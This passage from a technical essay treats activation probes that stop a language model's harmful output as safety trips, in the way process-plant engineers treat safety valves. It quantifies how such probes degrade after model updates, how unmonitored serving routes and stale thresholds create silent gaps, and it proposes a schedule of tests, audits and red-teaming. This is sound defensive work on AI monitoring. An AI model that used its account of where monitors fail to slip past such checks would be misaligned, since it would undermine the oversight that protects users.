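A valve that passed its test in January will have changed by June only through wear and dirt, but a developer may have replaced the guarded model several times by then. Duan measured the loss of AUROC after fine-tuning, and also the change in detection with false alarms limited to 5% of harmless cases, which is closer to what a trip does. The table gives median results over all twelve kinds of update, including weight compression.

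| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Change in detection | Updated probes with an AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −8.7 points | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −6.9 points | 4.0% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −13.8 points | 28.4% |
| Dangerous requests among similar harmless ones | 0.993 | −1.7 points | 0% |

If the specimen trip's detection rate fell by 8.7 percentage points, its miss rate would rise from 0.059 to 0.146, and it would miss about 533 harmful answers a year instead of 215. No part of the trip would have failed, its heartbeat signal would still arrive, and an obvious test prompt would probably still trigger it.

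Duan's results may understate the problem for a trip that reads the model's answer, because most of the probes read the last token of the prompt. In a small comparison, AUROC fell after an update by 0.082 for probes on responses and by 0.030 for probes on prompts.

Results from one update don't reliably predict results from another. Duan's most stable probes were trained on XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that look alike. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also used XSTest and found that ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC after fine-tuning taught a small model to refuse. On a larger model, which Duan also tested, they lost 8.1 points after an update with only 256 examples. Probes that compare activations with a fixed set of reference examples lost at most 1.2 points on that model, so a different design may reduce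 the problem.

The signal usually survives an update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The old probes failed because the updated model represented the same distinction along a different direction in its activations.

This allows a repair without new labels. The developer runs the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models and fits a formula that converts the new activations back into the old ones. In the toy example where two activations swapped places, the formula would swap them back, and the score would return from 0.04 to 0.96. Duan tested this repair, and it was enough in all 111 cases that needed one. The test was lenient, requiring only that the repair recover half the loss, but most of the reported results were close to the original performance.

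Duan also trained a statistical model to predict which probes an update would damage. It could help a developer with dozens of probes decide which to check first, but Duan warns that it cannot replace a new measurement. A repaired probe also needs a new measurement, because its threshold may have to change even if it ranks cases as well as before.

### Other changes that a calendar would miss

Thresholds need protection from casual changes. At Buncefield, everyone on the control room staff could change the alarm settings, although this seems to have played no part in the accident. Even an authorised change weakens the evidence gathered before it. Gao points out that the 95% guarantee for a certified threshold does not extend to a series of redeployments. If a developer certifies a new threshold for each of twelve releases, and each threshold has an independent 5% chance of being looser than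 certified, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be looser than certified.

A trip's false-alarm rate can change when traffic changes, even if the trip stays the same. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the probe exceeded its 10% false-alarm target on new tasks. A monitor that read only text did no better, with a false-alarm rate of 20.0%, so replacing the probe with a text classifier would not have avoided the problem.

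Changes in the serving software can leave whole groups of users outside the trip, for example when a new product connects to the model by another route. The clearest documented outage of an AI safeguard affected one such group, contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers against biological weapons did not run on their chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic itself disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. A gap like this counts towards the trip's unavailability whether it is deliberate or accidental.

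Suppose a route that carries 1% of all demands has no trip for eleven months. Over a year, this adds 0.01 × 11/12, or about 0.009, to the trip's unavailability, which is nine times the specimen's limit. A harmful test prompt sent through the main route every minute would activate the trip every time and so would not reveal the gap.

Counting the trips on each route would probably have revealed the gap. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their newest system, 133 million chats would produce about 66,500 flags. Contractors' chats may differ from ordinary ones, and Anthropic used earlier classifiers for part of the period, but a total of zero would be suspicious even if the expected number were a tenth of that.

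An outside review may also find gaps that the developer's staff no longer notice. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk report but had not done so.

### Two silent faults a year

Suppose a model trip develops two silent faults a year on average. An hourly test with a harmful prompt reveals 90% of them, and a quarterly audit finds the rest. The two terms of the formula are:

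- faults that the hourly test reveals: 0.9 × 2 × (1/8,760) ÷ 2 = 0.0001
- faults that only the audit reveals: 0.1 × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.025

The unavailability is therefore about 0.025, or nine days a year, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% of faults that the hourly test doesn't reveal. The limit in the specimen is 0.001. With a miss rate of 0.059, the PFD would be 0.083, and about 302 harmful answers a year would get through instead of 219.

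The damage would be more uneven than the average suggests. Most years have no fault of this kind. One occurs about once in five years and lasts six and a half weeks on average, long enough at ten demands a day to let through about 456 harmful answers.

HSE's rule of thumb for low-demand trips is that the demand rate multiplied by the longest test interval should be far below one. Here the product is about 910 (10 × 91), so users will almost certainly encounter the fault before the auditors find it. The formula still gives the share of demands that the trip misses, but the audit limits how long the outage lasts rather than preventing harm.

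The next table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Routine test | Audit | Unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, reveals 90% | Every three months | 0.025 |
| Every minute, reveals 90% | Every three months | 0.025 |
| Hourly, reveals 90% | Monthly | 0.0084 |
| Hourly, reveals 99% | Every three months | 0.0026 |
| Hourly, reveals 99% | Monthly | 0.0009 |

Testing every minute instead of every hour makes little difference, as with the partial tests of HSE's valve. Only the last row meets the specimen's limit. Developers who have an automated test would gain far more by sending it through a route they had left out than by running it more often, which will be tempting because it is easy.

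The formula also assumes that a fault is equally likely to start at any time. This is reasonable for a corroding valve, but most software faults start with a release. If a full test before each release caught half the faults that the hourly test misses, the unavailability in the first row would fall to about 0.013 with no extra audits.

The figures leave out repair time. If the service goes into its restricted mode within a minute of a failed test, the main effect of a long repair is that users lose some service. If it keeps running unprotected, two four-hour repairs a year add another 0.0009, which is almost the whole allowance.

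### A programme of tests

No standard prescribes a test programme for a model trip. The following one adapts plant practice to the specimen.

| Test | When | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat with a valid score and version label | Every token | A crashed or slow probe, or the wrong version | A plausible but wrong score |
| Seeded harmful case | Every minute on the main route, hourly on every other | A disconnected stop command, or a route without a trip | Harmful requests unlike the seeded ones |
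| Count of trips on each route | Daily | A silent route, or a sudden change in traffic | A slow decline |
| Full retest | Before any change to the model, probe, threshold or serving software goes live | A stale probe, or a threshold that no longer fits | A change that nobody recorded |
| Audit of settings and routes, with new harmful cases | Monthly | Forgotten bypasses, and a large rise in misses | A small rise in misses |
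| Red-teaming by people new to the trip | Twice a year, and after a publicised attack | New kinds of attack | Attacks that the testers don't think of |

A seeded case is a harmful exchange that the developer deliberately sends through the live service. Because the guarded model may refuse a harmful request sent alone, the service can feed it a stored harmful answer, token by token, as if the model had just written it. The model then computes the activations the probe reads. The test passes only if the probe's score crosses the threshold, the stop command follows, and the rest of the answer never reaches the test account.

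The trip must not treat the test account differently from any other account. If the probe's developers trained it to react to a special test phrase, the test would resemble the lever at Buncefield, which activated the switch without lifting the floating lid. It would check the wiring but not the probe's ability to detect real harm. The test account also should not have its own server or settings, because the result would apply only to that account.

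Testing a trip on tool calls needs more care, since a failed test could do real damage. The developer can give the agent a disposable database and check that the trip stops the command to delete it. The command should pass through the same software as customers' commands and differ only in its target.

The daily count uses false trips, which are otherwise a nuisance, to help check that the trip still works. At the specimen's limit of about 500 false trips a day, a route with 1% of the traffic has about five. If false trips are independent, that route has less than a 1% chance of a day without any, so a day with no trips is good reason to send a test case at once. Plants cannot use this check because their false trips are years apart.

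The full retest is the most demanding entry, and developers who release often will want to shorten it. Duan's results support a lighter check after compression, but not skipping the check, because up to 3.3% of probes still lost a lot of accuracy. The case for the full test is strong after even minor fine-tuning. This holds whether the developer merges the new adapter into the weights or keeps it separate, since the probes degraded almost equally in both cases.

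### Finding misses does not remove them

More frequent tests reduce unavailability because someone can restart a crashed probe sooner. For harmful requests that a working probe fails to detect, tests only measure the miss rate. Reducing that rate takes a better probe, a lower threshold or another layer.

SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), which sets out the method used by the Norwegian oil industry, lists a related concept, "test independent failures", next to PFD among its measures of lost safety. Brissaud and Lanternier likewise allow for systematic failures in the probability of failure. A probe's misses belong in the same category, but make up a much larger share of the total.

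The seeded cases that run every minute provide almost no information about the miss rate, because stopping the same prompt 525,600 times in a year counts as only one independent case. The monthly audit therefore needs new cases.

Suppose the auditors test the trip on 150 independent harmful cases and investigate when it misses 15 or more. With an unchanged miss rate of 0.059, they would expect about nine misses and would investigate needlessly about 3% of the time. If the miss rate had doubled, they would expect about 18 misses and would investigate 79% of the time. The doubling would let through another 215 harmful answers a year, so a one-in-five chance of overlooking it for another month may be acceptable. Detecting a smaller rise would take many more cases.

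Once developers have used the missed cases to improve the probe, those cases can no longer show how well it works on unseen requests. Developers can still use them to check that later versions keep the improvement, but the next audit needs a fresh set.

New testers are valuable for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red-teamers from the two countries tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers and found a range of vulnerabilities both before and after deployment. Skilled testing before release had therefore missed some weaknesses, and Anthropic has continued to give the government teams access to the newest versions of the system.
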